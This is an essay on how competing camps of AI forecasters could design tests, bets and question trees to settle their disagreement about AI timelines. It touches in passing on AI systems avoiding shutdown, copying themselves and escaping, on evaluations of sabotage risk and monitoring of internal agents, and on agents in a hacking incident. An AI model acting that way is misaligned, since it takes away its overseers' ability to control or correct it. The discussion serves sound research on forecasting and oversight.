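The experiment showed that an agent could publish an app, but not how often it would succeed. An agent that fails 95% of the time could still pass a single attempt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such tests can't reliably rank models because the same agent may do much better on one run than the next.

Judging by hand also has problems. The researchers had to decide which interventions counted against the agent, and they describe their treatment of the software crash as a judgement call. Reviewers need expertise in the task, and the records of a long run can be too large for anyone to check completely. Repeating a test a year later isn't a fair comparison, since the agent may find the earlier answer online.

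The project's later shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering of AI research but not the research itself, had similar limits. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team still disagreed about the cause of the failure after spending over a hundred hours on the records. Some members thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they got stuck on their early ideas and couldn't use criticism. Both agents stopped before spending half of their budget for AI use. A reader pointed out that part of the problem might be the software that managed the agents' time and notes rather than the model.

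Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their well-known views could influence how they run such studies, and they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. If members of the AI Futures Project helped choose the papers and the grading rules, and predicted how many papers would pass, they would find an unfavorable result much harder to dismiss.

### What Cotra and Narayanan said would change their minds

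In their 2025 conversation in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether various possible observations would change his views, and he suggested others. The last column gives a rough judgement of what had happened by November 2026.

| Observation | What it would change for Narayanan | Seen by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in games or simulations carry over to open-ended tasks | It would count strongly against his speed limit | Unclear, because outsiders don't know what models trained on |
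| A small team builds an agent that shops or plans weddings reliably, even if slowly and at great cost | He would find it "super convincing" | No clear demonstration |
| A general-purpose assistant handles email and books flights well enough that he would want to use it | His estimate of how quickly AI will affect the world | No clear demonstration, though agents have improved |
| Developers create a real-world skill, such as driving, almost entirely in a laboratory | It would be among the most convincing evidence | No clear demonstration |
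| Company records show AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums | Much of what he and Cotra discussed | Partly |
| Attackers gain on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves | He would accept that developers might have to stop at some level of ability | No agreed measure |
| A trial shows that AI can guide random high-school students through making smallpox | He could support some kind of pause, if it would keep the ability from attackers | No public result |

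The "partly" refers to Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. That figure doesn't show whether AI controls budgets or makes purchasing decisions.

The evidence on assistants is mixed. AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers and open-ended goals, reports that agents in 2025 sold $200 of merchandise and gained 98 newsletter subscribers with almost no human help. Many of their customers were already watching the project. Models from late 2025 did much better than those from early in the year, one of which often abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. This is progress towards Narayanan's test, but an assistant that people trust with their money would have to be much more reliable.

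Cotra said less about what would change her own mind. She wanted to know whether skills that AI learns from easily collected data would help it make money, survive outside a laboratory and avoid shutdown. She also said the world would be safer if developers needed billions of examples for every job, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first. Evidence that AI still needs that many examples should therefore reassure her. AI's failures at open-ended research are weak evidence of this, but the pace at Anthropic is evidence against it.

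Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said they would worry more if AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A demonstration of these abilities would probably give Narayanan little reason to change his policy views. He thinks people should already assume, partly as a precaution, that every model can escape and reproduce, and should build defences that don't depend on this being difficult.

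### Are yes-or-no questions too narrow?

Narayanan told Cotra that forecasters focus on "really, really narrow questions" because these have clear answers. He would rather test whole worldviews. Each side would list many indicators, researchers would collect the data, and people would judge which worldview fits the data better. He thinks this approach could test the claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI, although no single yes-or-no question captures it.

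The objection is reasonable because one benchmark score is weak evidence of whether AI will transform society. But relying on human judgement could bring back the original disagreement. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, shows what such a comparison might look like. It describes the fastest and slowest paths to AGI that Newman could defend and lists signs that would distinguish them. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on almost all of them in 2026.

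By late 2026, the evidence was mixed. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, capital spending was still growing quickly, and agents could do much longer tasks, all of which fit the fast path. But firms were still adopting AI slowly, and models still did badly at some work without clear right answers, which fit the slow path. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is hard to classify, because in Newman's slow scenario AI also speeds up the human researchers looking for breakthroughs "by only a factor of two", though that scenario runs to 2035.

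Someone can therefore support either path by choosing which signs to emphasise. Newman anticipated part of this problem when he wrote that slow adoption would not necessarily mean slow progress towards AGI if it didn't hold back AI development. The camps could avoid much of the problem by agreeing on a set of yes-or-no questions, and how much each should count, before they know the answers.

### Bets and conditional question trees

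A bet, like a useful test, requires two people to expect different things. Suppose A gives a result a 70% chance and B gives it 20%. A pays B $45, and B agrees to pay A $100 if the result occurs. A expects to receive $70 on average and B expects to pay $20, so each expects to gain $25. If two people claim to disagree but can't agree on terms for a bet on a result, they may not disagree about that result.

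A bet shows less about whether losing would change the loser's other views. Bets on catastrophe have a further problem, because someone who correctly predicts one might not survive to collect. The two sides can bet on an earlier event instead, but its outcome has to be evidence about whether catastrophe is likely.

In a well-known wager, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters how informative various questions, including this one, would be about whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. The Kurzweil–Kapor question scored only 0.27% of the maximum possible value of information.

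McCaslin and colleagues tried to find a better way to come up with forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would substantially change their estimate of the risk from AI and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, so the answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions and compared some of them with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

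Nine of the 13 questions they compared were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The highest scores were:

| Question from the interviews | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response fails, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut off many people's money, movement, internet access or vote, by 2030 | 3.55% |
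| Revenue from deep learning, in 2030 | 1.68% |

The best popular question scored 0.28%. A ninefold improvement is impressive, but it started from a very low base. The two highest-scoring questions also ask about disasters that society would want to prevent rather than wait for. The revenue question is more practical, and it suggests that at least one measure of adoption can matter to people who are sceptical of AI risk.

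The eight superforecasters were relatively sceptical, and the scores measure how much each person would learn rather than whether two people would disagree less. The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and say language models might help write or select the questions.

### Can language models find the cruxes?

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026) gives some reason for caution about using language models in this way. The study tested whether a model can predict which factual questions will divide its own forecasts. The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, many times each. They then compared pairs of forecasts to find the facts on which the two disagreed.

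The researchers also asked models to predict the cruxes beforehand, then grouped the predicted cruxes and the ones that mattered in the models' forecasts by meaning. For the basketball games, only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The models did worse than chance because the two lists differed systematically.

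Before one game, for example, a model's proposed crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about a more specific fact, whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Asking for more specific cruxes reduced the difference from chance by about a third.

Reber and colleagues mostly used small models, and they counted every crux equally, so a model might have missed mainly unimportant ones. None of this tests whether a model could identify the cruxes between two groups of people. Still, the results suggest that when using a model to help with AI forecasts, it is probably better to generate many forecasts and look for the facts on which they differ than to just ask for a list of cruxes. People from both camps could then be asked whether those facts matter to them.

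### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Cotra and Narayanan agreed in 2025 that outsiders should know more about how AI companies use their own systems. Cotra imagined seeing the companies' internal trials and records of how much authority they gave to AI. Narayanan "strongly" supported this kind of transparency and thought it would restrict companies much less than a ban on releasing powerful open models.

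Since then, outside evaluators have gained some of this access. METR's *Featured Research* lists joint work with companies on sabotage risks, on Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and on the agents involved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace had the clearest effect on forecasts. Soon afterwards, the AI Futures Project moved its dates several years earlier.

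That effect widened the gap between the camps. Evaluators found something that one camp considered very important, but prominent sceptics either disputed its implications or wanted to see more of the evidence. A result that only one camp accepts can push the two further apart, even if both would have changed their minds had they trusted it equally.

Shared data does not guarantee agreement, even within METR. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Outside access is more likely to narrow the disagreement if both camps agree on how to do the calculation before anyone sees the data.

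### Five tests the camps could agree on now

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected AI to start a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, so no result before the mid-2030s could have refuted it. Its November forecasts are much easier to test. The AI Futures Project would probably give each question below a much higher chance of a "yes" than Narayanan, Kapoor or Naam would. This is inferred from their published views, and the thresholds are only suggestions.

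| Question | Date | Who would publish the data |
|---|---|---|
| Are Anthropic's models improving at least four times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025? | June 2028 | Anthropic, with METR checking |
| In 20 new shadow evaluations, do graders chosen by both camps accept at least half of the agents' papers? | December 2027 | CRUX |
| Can agents working alone complete 80% of real research tasks that take a person an hour? | October 2027 | OpenAI |
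| Can a general-purpose agent make 600 purchases and bookings on ordinary websites without a costly mistake? | December 2028 | Any independent evaluator |
| Does AI clearly beat teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events? | December 2028 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Before each test, both camps should record how likely they think a "yes" is and how each answer would change their forecast of catastrophe. They could then use the formula above to see whether the test is worth running. They should also agree to cancel or postpone the test if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that no one does.

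The fourfold threshold is above METR's present range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should push the pace well beyond that range by mid-2028, unless computing power or a shortage of ideas limits progress. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so a "yes" should matter to them. The camps would have to agree on the benchmarks in advance, because they would still disagree about what progress on easily graded tasks alone meant.

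The shadow evaluations would address that weakness by testing research that is hard to grade, but twenty papers is a small sample. If graders accepted ten, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, so a result near the threshold would do little to settle the disagreement. The test could only separate success rates that are far apart. For example, agents that succeed 20% of the time would almost never get ten papers accepted, while agents that succeed 80% of the time almost always would.

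The rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures put the 80% time horizon on its test at 13 minutes in March 2026 and 16 minutes in October. At that growth rate, it will reach about 23 minutes by October 2027. If it instead doubles every 3.6 months, like METR's latest trend, it will reach about 2.7 hours. A one-hour threshold falls well between the two. OpenAI would have to reuse the same sample of real tasks, and time people on some of them, so that changes in what its staff ask for don't affect the result.

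The shopping test is close to the observation that Narayanan said would be very convincing. An agent that completed 600 varied tasks without a costly mistake would almost certainly have an error rate below one in 200, about the level at which the purchasing agent in the earlier example began to save money. In their joint Asterisk essay, both camps thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at booking a flight. Such a failure would be hard to reconcile with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

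One advantage of the forecasting test is that Narayanan and Kapoor have already predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* criticises this prediction and expects it to prove false. Hundreds of short-term questions, graded by Brier score instead of a judge's opinion, could settle the dispute within a year or two. The test would also examine one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for optimism about control, that some tasks leave little room for any intelligence to do much better than well-trained people.
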